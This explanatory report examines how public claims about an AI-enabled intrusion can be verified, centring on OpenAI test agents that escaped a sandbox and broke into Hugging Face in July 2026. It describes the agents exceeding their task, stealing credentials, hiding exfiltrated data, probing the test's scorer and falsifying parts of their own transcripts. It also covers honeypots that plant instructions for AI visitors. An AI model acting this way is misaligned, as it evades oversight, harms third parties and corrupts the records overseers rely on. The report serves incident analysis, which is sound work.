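# How public claims of AI-enabled intrusions can be checked: platform records, police reports and disclosures by AI labs

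## What a claim of an AI intrusion asserts, and who holds the records

An AI-enabled intrusion is unauthorized access to a computer system in which an AI model does a substantial part of the work, with or without a human directing it. The model usually works as an agent, meaning that software around it lets it use tools over many steps, for instance to run commands. Most of what the public knows about such intrusions comes from self-disclosure, a company's own account of an incident in which it was the victim or the source. The evidence for these accounts is mostly in private computer records. Outsiders can check an account only as far as the holders of those records publish them, show them to someone independent, or give them to the police or a court.

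The best-documented case dates from July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do, in this case how well it can hack. The test ran in a sandbox, a computing environment that OpenAI meant to keep cut off from other systems. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In outline:

- 8 July: OpenAI's agents reach the internet from the sandbox and start looking for material about their test on Hugging Face.
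- 11 to 13 July: the agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that run its live service.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent system. It names neither an attacker nor a model.
- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) announces that its models were responsible.
- 28 July: Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline, which Willison (2026) called "extremely detailed".
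- 26 August: OpenAI publishes a technical report. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, publish their own investigation the same day.

Even the start date depends on whose records one uses. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions and begins early on 9 July. It probably starts earlier because Hugging Face worked partly from records the agents had left on an outside machine, which they were already using before they got into Hugging Face.

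### The parts of the claim

The claim "An AI broke into our systems" contains at least seven assertions: that an intrusion happened, what it reached, that software agents rather than people at keyboards did the work, which model was used, who ran it, how much a human directed it, and why the model acted as it did. A company can have strong proof of one of these and only a guess about another.

The victim is in the best position to prove that an intrusion happened and what it reached. Its evidence is its logs, the records a computer system makes of events such as logins, requests and commands. Accounts of what the intruder reached tend to change, however. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, but left open whether customer data was affected. By late July the company had narrowed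 the customer content to five datasets, all apparently related to the test, plus some operational data about search queries. In August, OpenAI reported that its agents had also run code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. A company's statement that it found "no evidence" of something is only as reliable as its logging, and an intruder with enough access may be able to change the logs.

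It is harder to establish whether agents or people did the work, because a log does not record who was typing. Investigators infer it from speed, volume and odd reactions. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes an early attempt using decoy servers, which recorded more than eight million interactions over three months. The researchers planted instructions that a language model might obey and timed the replies. Only a handful of sessions looked like AI. One visitor followed the instructions with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, which is consistent with an agent. Another also followed them but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and the researchers thought this was probably a human. Timing alone would not have been enough to tell, because an ordinary script is also fast, and an agent can be slow if a person approves each step.

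Attribution means identifying who or what carried out an intrusion, including which AI model. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) separate the "who" from the "what" and explain why the "what" is difficult for a victim to establish. The defender sees the requests that arrive and the commands that run on the target, but the agent's messages and internal state stay on the attacker's side. To get around this, they use a decoy service that makes the agent write something, such as a change request, before giving it what it requested. A classifier then compares the wording with samples from known models. Combined with getting the agent to name its own model, this method identified the right model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time.

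That is a good result, but the method would probably not have identified the model in the Hugging Face case. It needs decoys in place beforehand and samples from the model for comparison. The model that did most of the work at Hugging Face was an internal OpenAI prototype, so no outsider had samples. Without this method, outsiders need luck to identify the model. Pasquini and colleagues mention a campaign in which Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat intelligence team, could name the model only because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files.

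Investigators may know which model was used without knowing who ran it. If an attacker uses a model through a lab's own service, the lab has an account record to start from. If the attacker downloads an open-weight model (one released for anyone to run) and runs it privately, the developer has no record of the session. The Hugging Face case was unusually simple in this respect because the company that built the models was also running them.

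The autonomy claim is that the AI chose and carried out the steps without a human directing them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* quoted two researchers who disagreed about this. Hannes Cools of the University of Amsterdam objected that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and that the AI had followed its prompt. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University called the attack "almost entirely self-directed."

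They are partly talking about different decisions, and a claim of autonomy can be checked only when it is clear which decision it is about. OpenAI staff chose the test, reduced the safeguards and launched the runs. Less than two weeks before the agents turned to Hugging Face, an alert had led OpenAI's responders to agents misusing internal systems during the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Those were all human decisions, but the published record doesn't show a person picking Hugging Face as a target, so Shea-Blymyer has the stronger case on that point.

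Early accounts did worst on motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's first announcement gave much the same explanation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined records that only OpenAI had and found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked. Many already had the answer and believed, wrongly, that the scorer would reject it because of how they had obtained it. The list of stolen files fits both explanations, so Hugging Face could hardly have told which was right.

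### What the records look like

Wijk and colleagues read transcripts, which are the lab's records of individual agent runs. A transcript contains the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls (requests to run a command or use some other tool), and sometimes its written reasoning. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had argued for keeping records of agents' inputs and outputs, which it called "activity logs", partly because they let an investigator tie an agent's behavior to a particular user's choices.

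An ordinary log at Hugging Face might show which account read a file, and when. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a line of an agent's reasoning from the middle of the attack: "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF [Hugging Face]." This line shows that the agent had registered that its task did not cover what it was about to do, which no log on the victim's side could have shown.

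Few people see this material. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and so usually lack sensitive items such as an agent's reasoning. They recommend that developers and companies that deploy agents keep such records and give them to investigators on request, along with documentation of the system and its tools. Transcripts can also be unreliable, as Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale.

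An indicator of compromise is a concrete trace, such as an address, a file fingerprint or an account name, that others can look for in their own logs. Indicators are much smaller than logs or transcripts, and companies can share them without revealing everything else, which makes them the easiest way for a third party to test a claim. Hugging Face extracted some during its investigation, but its post of 16 July listed none, so a reader who ran a similar service had nothing to search for. Indicators were still useful in private, where matching credentials and a shared account name led OpenAI and Hugging Face to connect their two investigations on 20 July.

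That was corroboration, which here means agreement between records kept by parties who could not have copied from each other. Agreement between published accounts is weaker evidence. OpenAI wrote on 28 July that it was contributing to Hugging Face's post-mortem, so where the two companies' later reports agree, a reader cannot assume that they reached their conclusions independently.

### Who holds what

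A platform operator is a company that runs an online service others use. In the table below, an intermediary is a platform operator whose service the intruder used to reach the victim.

| Holder | Records | What they can settle | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Logs of its servers, accounts and stored data | That an intrusion happened, when, and what it reached; often that software did the work | The victim and whoever it lets in |
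| AI lab | Transcripts, prompts, safety settings, customer accounts | Which model acted, what instructions it had, what reasoning it wrote down | Lab staff; outside researchers on the lab's terms |
| Testing contractor (a firm that runs evaluations for a lab) | Test setup, network rules, traffic leaving the sandbox | What the task was, and whether the agents were supposed to have internet access | The contractor and the lab, as their contract allows |
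| Intermediary | Logins, account ownership, stored files, connections in and out | The route from the source to the victim, and whose account the intruder used | The intermediary; the account's owner for some of it |
| Outside forensic firm | Copies of its client's records, and its own analysis | Whether the client's account fits the client's records | The client and its lawyers; the public if the client agrees |
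| Police | Victims' reports, and records that companies hand over or a court orders them to produce | Who was behind an account, and what that person intended | Investigators and prosecutors; the public if a case reaches court |

The Hugging Face case had no testing contractor, because OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure, but it had several intermediaries. OpenAI counted four accounts on four outside services that its agents had entered, in addition to various public web tools. One account belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and another was on a storage service that OpenAI's report calls only "Organization 1". Leaving out the name may be fair to a company that did nothing wrong, but it prevents journalists and researchers from asking that company about its logs.

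The agents got out through a flaw in software made by the company JFrog, but the logs of the escape were OpenAI's, because OpenAI was running its own copy of the software.

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and OpenAI's report lists CrowdStrike among the experts "retained to assist counsel". An outside forensic firm hired on those terms can examine far more than any journalist can, but the client normally decides what is made public. The police have made even less public. Hugging Face wrote that it had reported the incident to law enforcement, and Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, noted that the FBI declined to comment.

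### One sentence from 16 July

Hugging Face said in its first post that the intrusion "was driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI had not yet made the connection at that point, so Hugging Face based the claim on its own findings.

There was strong evidence that an intrusion had happened and that software was doing the work. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events, spread over many short-lived computing environments, and no team of people works like that over a weekend. The post did not explain where the log came from. The late-July timeline took a very similar number of actions from the agents' own records on the outside machine and checked them against Hugging Face's platform logs. If this was the same log, the evidence on 16 July was already better than a victim normally has.

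Hugging Face reasonably inferred that an AI agent was involved, because it thought the attacker's software looked like a framework built for security research with agents. It said it did not know which model was used, and it was wrong in suggesting either a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model.

The phrase "end to end" covered more of the attack than Hugging Face could see. The attack began inside OpenAI's test environment, and on 16 July Hugging Face had no records from there. Its records started, at the earliest, with activity on the outside machine.

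Hugging Face had very little evidence for the word "autonomous". To show that no human was directing the agents, it would have needed their instructions, and it did not know whose agents they were. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* still presented the case as a shift "from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations", and mentioned near the end that Hugging Face had not publicly identified the attacker or the type of model. The transcripts have since supported Hugging Face's use of the word, but its logs would have looked much the same if a person had picked the target on Friday evening and then left the agents to work alone.

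## What a breached platform can establish from its own logs

Hugging Face published two accounts of the intrusion. The first, on 16 July, came before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, so it shows what a victim can work out alone. The second, a technical timeline titled *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), is dated 27 July. By then Hugging Face had spent eleven more days analysing its logs and knew whose agents were involved.

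### The alert

Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out the important security signals from its servers. In a post on 16 July, it said this system had caught the intrusion by connecting several signals. It also said it had improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that the alert about this intrusion did not reach one that quickly.

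The company was more candid on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a detailed summary, several monitoring systems produced signals during the attack, but the alerts did not get the priority they needed. Secondary accounts differ on what failed. In noze's reading, nothing connected the signals in time. According to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the AI system did connect them but failed to alert the on-call team. Rob T. Lee, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organization, adds that each early probe, taken alone, looked too minor to escalate.

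The agents were busiest on Saturday 11 July. The last action Hugging Face recovered dates from Monday afternoon, after its security team had cut network access. The missed alert delayed the company's response by a weekend, but staff later found the signals in the logs.

### Counting the actions

The 16 July post includes both "more than 17,000 recorded events" and "tens of thousands of automated actions", without explaining the difference. The more exact timeline covers roughly 17,600 actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, which the investigators sorted into about 6,280 clusters. The interactive replay that accompanies Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* gives a total of 17,613. The daily counts that noze reproduces (3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130) add up to that total, so the published figures are at least consistent with each other.

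The total is a minimum, because it includes only actions that Hugging Face could recover. It is also a poor measure of damage. The security company HiddenLayer studied some of the agents' own files for *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) and found that most of the agents' attempts had failed.

While shutting down the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved the agents' own logs from the outside machine, a customer's container at Modal. The logs contained the agents' commands and their submissions to OpenAI's test. Investigators compared these logs with Hugging Face's records of requests to its service and activity on its data-processing servers.

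Each set of logs helps cover the other's weakness. The agents' logs record what they tried to do, including failed attempts, but an intruder's own records can be incomplete or false. Investigators can compare them with Hugging Face's logs, which record what its servers did but often not what the intruder was trying to achieve. Suppose the agents' log contains a command to read a file, and a Hugging Face server recorded someone opening that file a moment later. Both logs would have to be wrong in the same way for the file not to have been opened. If the server recorded nothing, the command probably failed or never arrived, and investigators know not to count it as damage.

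This check works only for actions that involved Hugging Face's systems. The first two days account for 4,914 of the 17,613 actions (28%), and OpenAI dates the first leak of files from Hugging Face's production servers to 11 July. Much of the earlier activity took place on other companies' systems, where Hugging Face had only the agents' record of events. The timeline summary that Schneier quotes does not include the number of actions the company matched. Hugging Face also held both sets of logs when it compared them, so outsiders have to trust it for both.

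The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, so investigators needed the key to read those parts of the logs. According to noze, a plain search found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after reconstructing the key. A company that relied on the plain search could have underreported its losses without knowing it.

### Could a person with scripts have left the same traces?

Hugging Face based its claim of an autonomous attacker partly on the number of actions, which is weaker evidence than it seems. The attacker took 17,613 actions over about 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds, rising to one every 11 seconds on the busiest day. Nobody types commands at that rate for days, but an ordinary script could run them all in an afternoon. A person can also write a script that rents machines briefly and then discards them. These traces therefore rule out one person typing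 the commands by hand, but little else.

By noze's account, the agents took full control of a server at 19:53 on 11 July and connected it to Hugging Face's internal network at 21:23. At 22:43 they were using a stolen credential that a configuration mistake had given administrator rights over several groups of servers. An attacker could not have planned for that mistake without already knowing about it, and scripts handle surprises badly, so something was reading the results and choosing what to do next.

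A skilled person could have done that too, and could have taken three such steps in three hours. Hugging Face itself accepted that a capable human could have found the same flaws, as Tech Trenches notes. But one person could not easily keep making such choices for days, in many places at once. A team with good tools might manage it for a while, so such sustained activity is strong evidence of AI but not proof.

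The agents' mistakes are better evidence of AI involvement than their skill. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* summarizes a post-mortem that Lee co-wrote and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published in late July. According to that summary, the agents kept repeating actions that had already worked, followed sharp technical moves with malformed and pointless commands, and filled the logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text. HiddenLayer found that the agents had built the same login tool at least three times and had guessed file names one after another when a single directory listing would have shown them the names.

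A script also repeats itself, but it runs the same code each time, and a person who has a working tool normally reuses it. Rebuilding the same tool from scratch would be unusual for either, but likely for copies of a language model that have no information about each other's work. The incoherent text is even harder to explain without a language model, unless somebody planted it to make the attack look AI-driven.

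So Hugging Face had good grounds for saying that AI agents were choosing many of the steps, but these traces don't show that the agents acted alone. A person who watched them and occasionally stepped in would have left the same repetition, bursts of activity and nonsense. Mari DeGrazia, who teaches digital forensics, claimed about as much as the evidence of 16 July supported when she summarized the first disclosure in *When Frontier Models Say No*: "The attack was conducted, or the threat actor was assisted, by AI."

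The Cloud Security Alliance was more definite, writing that "No human directed the attack." It could write this because OpenAI had by then explained where the agents came from. The post-mortem also isn't an independent reading of the logs. Hugging Face's security team reviewed it, and had walked several hundred security leaders through the attack at an Alliance event, which the event's host, Evron, describes in *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*.

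Timing could provide some evidence of whether a person approved the important steps. A supervisor needs time to read and sleep, so investigators could look for pauses before each escalation. The daily totals are too coarse for this. Activity dropped sharply on 10 July, which would fit a person taking a break, but would also fit agents that had not yet found a way in. Hugging Face has times to the minute and could run the test.

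### Using an AI model to read the logs

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The models refused because the work required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face wrote that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

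The company used the model to decode the agents' messages, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials that the agents had touched, extract indicators of compromise, and separate real damage from decoys. Decoding errors are easy to catch because a wrong key produces garbage, and the agents' messages carried checksums (short codes that reveal whether a message has changed). Staff can check the list of credentials against the systems that issued them. Separating damage from decoys takes judgment, and mistakes are easy to miss. If the model wrongly labels a real theft as a decoy, the theft is left out of the account and nobody has a reason to look at it again.

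The logs were also hard to interpret. Lee writes in the SANS Institute piece that they were full of agents' monologues and evidence that the agents had partly invented. Fragments of code from the test were scattered across the servers, and the responders could not tell them from rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. They rebuilt roughly a third of the infrastructure from clean copies, which Lee thinks is better than trying to reconstruct an attack path that may be partly hallucinated. That seems right for getting a service running safely again, but a company can rebuild a server without finding out what happened on it.

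Log text written by an attacker's language model could also mislead a language model investigating the breach, even if nobody intended it to. The honeypot researchers used the same weakness to catch AI visitors by planting instructions for them to obey.

Neither the 16 July post nor the timeline summary gives an error rate for GLM-5.2 or the number of its findings that a person checked. If staff had classified a few hundred randomly chosen actions without seeing the model's answers, readers would have some idea of how often it was wrong, and in which direction.

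### What Hugging Face could not see

Hugging Face guessed that the model was either a hosted one with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both guesses were wrong, and both implied that an outsider was misusing a model. The company may have thought this because commercial models had just refused even to read the attack, so the model that carried it out presumably had no such limits. In fact, a developer was running its own model with reduced safeguards, a possibility Hugging Face did not mention.

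According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face told OpenAI on 20 July that the name of an internal OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. Either Hugging Face had not noticed the name by 16 July, or it did not want to accuse a company on that evidence alone. Such caution would have been reasonable, since an intruder can mention a server it has no connection to.

Hugging Face could not count its attackers. The summary of its timeline refers throughout to "the agent", in the singular, but the later outside investigation found roughly 1,200 agents, according to Redwood Research. When many agents work through one outside machine and share credentials, they look to the victim like one intruder who keeps forgetting and repeating earlier work. HiddenLayer had the same problem with the agents' files. It listed parallel copies as one possible cause of the repetition, along with limited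 memory and machines that reset between runs, but could not tell which was right.

The tools did not make the purpose of the attack any clearer. HiddenLayer found searches for material about the test, but also tools for going through stored backups and listing everything in a cloud account. An attacker with much broader aims could have had the same toolkit.

### What changed between the two accounts

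| Subject | 16 July | 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | More than 17,000 events | About 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters |
| Dates | "Over a weekend" | 9 to 13 July, with times to the minute |
| Source of the attack | Unknown | OpenAI models taking a hacking test |
| Way in | Two flaws that let the intruder run code | One flaw that leaked files, and one that let the intruder run code |
| Customer data | Still under review | Five datasets, plus operational records of search queries |
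| Software | Published packages clean | Packages still clean, but the intruder had been able to change source code |
| Detection | AI-assisted monitoring caught the attack | Monitoring produced signals, but the alert lacked priority |

OpenAI provided the information about the attack's source, and the rest came mostly from further work on the logs. Elastic, a security software company, describes the new explanation of how the agents got in as a clarification, but the explanation also corrects the first post, which had described both flaws as ways to run code.

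Hugging Face's network records ruled out bulk copying from an internal database that the agents had read, according to noze. Such records show how much data moved and where it went, so they can rule out one large transfer more reliably than many small ones. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that finding no bulk extraction "doesn't mean" that nothing left. Data did leave by other routes. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent downloading a 731 MB file of private test material from a user's account.

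The finding on source code has a similar limit. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized commits, branches (working copies of the code) or workflow changes. OpenAI later reported that agents had modified a private code repository and proposed a change, and that the branch was gone before anything reached the released software. Both reports can be true if the review covered only what remained in the code afterward, but someone who read only the first would probably not guess that agents had modified a repository.

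On 29 July, Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had "quietly updated" the published timeline to make clear that the agents had not compromised Modal itself. The posts link to their source text on GitHub, a code-hosting site that keeps earlier versions of files, so readers can trace such edits.

### What outsiders could check

The replay shows the attack hour by hour, but its commands are "representative", and Hugging Face removed or altered the credentials, server names and indicators of compromise. Hugging Face had good reasons to withhold live credentials and internal names, but other platform operators still had little to search for in their own logs.

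The agents had left better evidence in the public Hugging Face repositories they used to store tools and stolen data. HiddenLayer found two of these repositories during the incident and retrieved 510 files. Hugging Face had also sent the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where subscribers can still examine copies that Hugging Face does not control. The uploads run from 17:01 UTC on 11 July to 01:38 the next morning, which covers the hours when, by Hugging Face's account, the agents took over the server and found the administrator credential. The files support the most serious part of the timeline because they show agents gaining full control of a machine and exploiting an internal access system.

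The files cover only about 8% of the intrusion's duration and contain no trace of how the agents first got in. HiddenLayer could not read many of the encrypted files and acknowledged that it could not independently prove where the files came from. It had also read Hugging Face's timeline before publishing, so its interpretation of the files is less independent than the files themselves.

A larger check came on 25 September, when Swarm traces published *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. Its researchers had found a long trail of shortened web links in which the agents had stored pieces of code, and they wrote programs that reassembled more than 80,000 payloads. Hugging Face confirmed that these matched its own findings. This is good evidence that Hugging Face's decoding of the agents' code, much of it done with GLM-5.2, was broadly right.

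The company had known that the agents used link shorteners, but not about this list of links. It told the researchers that it already had the same payloads. The links contained Hugging Face access keys, which the company had revoked in July, and stayed publicly available for more than two months.

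## How records from several companies were matched

Hugging Face had logs of an attack by unknown agents, and OpenAI had agents misbehaving inside its own network, but for several days nobody connected the two. Neither company identified the intruder on its own. Most public information about how they made the connection comes from OpenAI.

### From 17 to 20 July

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's first post, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Nothing in OpenAI's technical report suggests that it suspected its own agents, which had stopped attacking Hugging Face four days earlier.

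The alert that led to the identification came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory, the JFrog software through which the agents had escaped. The alert at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. OpenAI had failed to act on earlier signs of trouble, but this time responders traced the activity to runs of ExploitGym, the hacking test, and began stopping those runs at 17:37.

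The responders also examined a file that the agents had stored publicly on the service of another company, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". The file led them to a single account there, which the agents had been using to store tools and stolen data. OpenAI preserved the account's files, and on 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among them.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to get the credentials cancelled. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them, so the old ones no longer worked. It also said its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI went public the next day.

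Retellings make the match seem clearer than it was. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. In his version, OpenAI realized it was responsible when it learned that the credentials had already been revoked. OpenAI's written report mentions only two rotated credentials, and says the match made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

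The number matters because Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that it was starting "a broader precautionary rotation of secrets". If a company is replacing everything, it may already have rotated any credential that someone sends it. OpenAI's report describes the two as credentials that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken, which is much better evidence, but the report doesn't say how many OpenAI found in total.

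### What the matches could prove

A credential is usually a long random string, so two investigations won't find the same one by chance, but they could if two intruders got it from the same source. OpenAI said its agents had found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. The login for the Organization 1 account came from a public archive of leaked text. An unrelated intruder could therefore have had some of the same credentials, or even used the same account.

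OpenAI doesn't specify whether the two rotated credentials were leaked or whether the agents stole them from inside Hugging Face's servers. Stolen credentials would be far stronger evidence than leaked ones. The server name is stronger evidence than the leaked credentials or the account, because an outsider would have had little reason to know or use it.

All three matches are strong because the records were fixed before the companies shared their findings. Hugging Face had already rotated the two credentials and OpenAI had already preserved the account's files, so neither could have adjusted those records to fit the other's. The conversation itself is weaker evidence, because OpenAI's report is unclear about whether Hugging Face brought up the Organization 1 account unprompted or recognized it after OpenAI mentioned it. Companies in this position could exchange hashes (short codes computed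 from each item, which reveal a match without revealing the item) before they talk.

A bigger gap was that the matches didn't show that the intruder was OpenAI's. They were evidence that both companies were dealing with the same intruder, but OpenAI could have been a second victim. If a criminal group had broken into both companies and kept what it stole in one account, OpenAI would have found Hugging Face credentials in that account, and Hugging Face could easily have found the name of an OpenAI server in its own logs.

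OpenAI's records ruled this out by tying the activity to its test runs. Hugging Face could not have made that last connection without OpenAI's cooperation.

### How far three matches should move a doubter

Someone who doubts that the two companies were dealing with the same intruder might put the probability at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If each match is 20 times as likely with one intruder as with two unconnected ones, each match multiplies those odds by 20 under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

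| Matches | Odds of a single intruder | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| Two | 400 to 99 | 80% |
| Three | 8,000 to 99 | 99% |

After one match, a doubter should still think the incidents are probably unconnected. After three, only someone who was extremely sure of that at the start should still think so. Someone who started out putting the chance of a connection at one in a thousand would end up putting it at about 89%.

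Multiplying like this is valid only if the matches are independent, so that one coincidence wouldn't make the next more likely, and here they may not have been. The agents' files at Organization 1 were publicly accessible, so an unrelated intruder could have found them, taken credentials and tools, and carried all three traces into Hugging Face together. Suppose the doubter thinks there was a 1% chance of something like this if there were two intruders. The three matches together can then multiply the odds by at most 100, which leaves the doubter about 50% sure that there was only one intruder.

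Organization 1's login records would help because they could show whether anyone else had been using the account. More matches from the same account would hardly help.

### Modal

In its update of 28 July, OpenAI did not name the four outside services where its agents had entered accounts. The agents used one account as a relay and another for storage. They only read data from the other two, which OpenAI said played no part in breaking into Hugging Face.

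Fortune (2026) noted that neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had named Modal in their late-July accounts, and that Reuters was the first to report the name. In the Reuters story, Seetharaman, Satter and Cai cited a Modal executive and two other sources. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed that the agents had used a customer's application running on Modal. He said the customer had left it open to anyone on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Modal's platform was not compromised in any way."

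Modal is best placed to know whether its denial is true, but it also has the most to lose if the denial is false. OpenAI's report supports the denial, describing agents that gained full control inside the customer's container but did not reach the platform underneath. But the report also quotes Modal's denial, so the two sources are not entirely independent. Bubna did not explain how Modal knew what the agents had done. Modal may have checked its own logs, or it may have repeated what OpenAI told it, since OpenAI had been notifying the owners of affected services.

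Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, from one unnamed source, that the application was connected to CyberGym, an earlier hacking test by the Berkeley researchers behind ExploitGym. Modal would not discuss its customer or comment on the reported connection. Jingxuan He, one of the Berkeley researchers, didn't know who had set the application up, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. OpenAI confirmed the CyberGym connection four weeks after the Axios report. Modal could presumably have confirmed it quickly by looking up the account.

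Modal's logs might also settle two smaller discrepancies. The application required no login, according to Bubna and the main text of OpenAI's report, but the report's table of events includes agents sharing a key for it. Willison, working from OpenAI's talk, describes the application as having a weak key. It matters somewhat to the customer whether the application had no access control or a weak one.

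The accounts also differ on when the activity began. OpenAI says its agents first ran code on this machine at 08:30 UTC on 9 July, which is six hours after the first action in Hugging Face's timeline. That timeline, which Schneier quotes, draws on the same machine's logs. The early entries may be ordinary submissions to the application, or OpenAI may have missed something. The mismatch is weak evidence that the accounts are independent, because two companies that had agreed on a story would probably have fixed it.

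### JFrog's public records

JFrog had no logs of the escape, but it does keep a public list of security flaws in its products. Each entry has a description, a date and a CVE number, the software industry's identifier for a known flaw. JFrog added only one entry between September 2024 and 26 July 2026, then 13 on 27 July and another 30 by 28 August, a clear sign that something had happened to Artifactory.

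Several entries fit OpenAI's account. One of the flaws JFrog published on 27 July, a month before OpenAI's technical report, let ordinary users obtain administrator rights, which matches what OpenAI says its agents did on 26 June. Another flaw published that day fits OpenAI's account of a second takeover on 13 July. A third entry, from 12 August, has the CVE number that OpenAI gives in its report for an attack on its own systems.

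JFrog learned of the flaws from OpenAI, so its account of them isn't independent. But JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws, and a security researcher with an affected version of Artifactory could in principle reproduce them too. Few other parts of the story can be checked without trusting one of the companies involved.

The list can't show that anyone used a flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65616* (2026) is a public history of the entry that fits the events of 26 June. Its field for known exploitation read "none" on 27 July, although the agents had exploited the flaw a month earlier if the match with OpenAI's account is right. The history also shows that JFrog reserved the number on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI says it reported the flaw on 6 July. A vendor may reserve a number well after it hears of a flaw, so the two dates are compatible, but the public record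 doesn't confirm the earlier one.

A credit to OpenAI for finding a flaw doesn't mean that the agents used that flaw to get out, because OpenAI's models also found Artifactory flaws during the company's review after the incident. Willison noted in July that JFrog's release notes credited eight flaws to OpenAI staff, and CVE Field Guide's *CVE-2026-68759* (2026) lists OpenAI as the finder of a flaw published in August.

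Other databases repeat these entries. *CVE-2026-66014 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), covers another of the July flaws, but the NVD draws on public information when it adds to an entry. Such copies are useful if JFrog changes its own page, but they aren't independent confirmation.

JFrog's blog post, *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), is weaker evidence than the company's list because it retells OpenAI's account of what the models did, which JFrog had no way to observe. The post also praises the speed of the repair, and an update of 5 August adds that OpenAI was running a "fully patched system less than two days after the first security event". JFrog doesn't say which event it means. If it was counting from 5 July, when OpenAI discovered the first takeover, the patches covered only the flaws known at the time, because agents were back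 on the internet through Artifactory on 8 July.

### Organization 1

The account at Organization 1 was the most important outside record connecting the two investigations, but outsiders can check almost nothing about it. OpenAI says the agents stored credentials, tools and responses from other services there from 9 to 13 July, and that it found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of one customer's account. Organization 1 has not confirmed this under its own name.

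The files were once public. OpenAI arranged to preserve and then remove them, which was responsible because they exposed live credentials. As a result, a researcher who wants to examine the match now has to ask OpenAI or find out who Organization 1 is.

OpenAI could reduce this problem without naming the company, for example by publishing hashes of the preserved files. Anyone who had downloaded a copy in July could then show that it was genuine. Organization 1 could also give its login records to an outside investigator, who could report whether anyone else had used the leaked login.

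### Why intermediaries make good witnesses, and why they say so little

An intermediary usually cares much less than the victim or the AI lab about which model did what. A victim may want its attacker to seem unusually sophisticated, since that makes the breach easier to excuse, and a lab has its own reasons to exaggerate or downplay an incident. An intermediary's systems also log connections routinely, before anyone knows there will be a dispute, and may record both ends of the route. Modal, for instance, might be able to match requests arriving from OpenAI's network with requests leaving for Hugging Face.

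That evidence can disappear quickly. Many services delete detailed connection logs after a few weeks, and a container may leave no records once it shuts down. Reuters named Modal 19 days after the agents first ran code there, and OpenAI's technical report came out after 48 days. A service that kept logs for only 30 days and first learned of its role from the technical report would have had nothing left to check. Early direct notice from OpenAI would have given it time to save its logs, but OpenAI hasn't published the dates of its notices.

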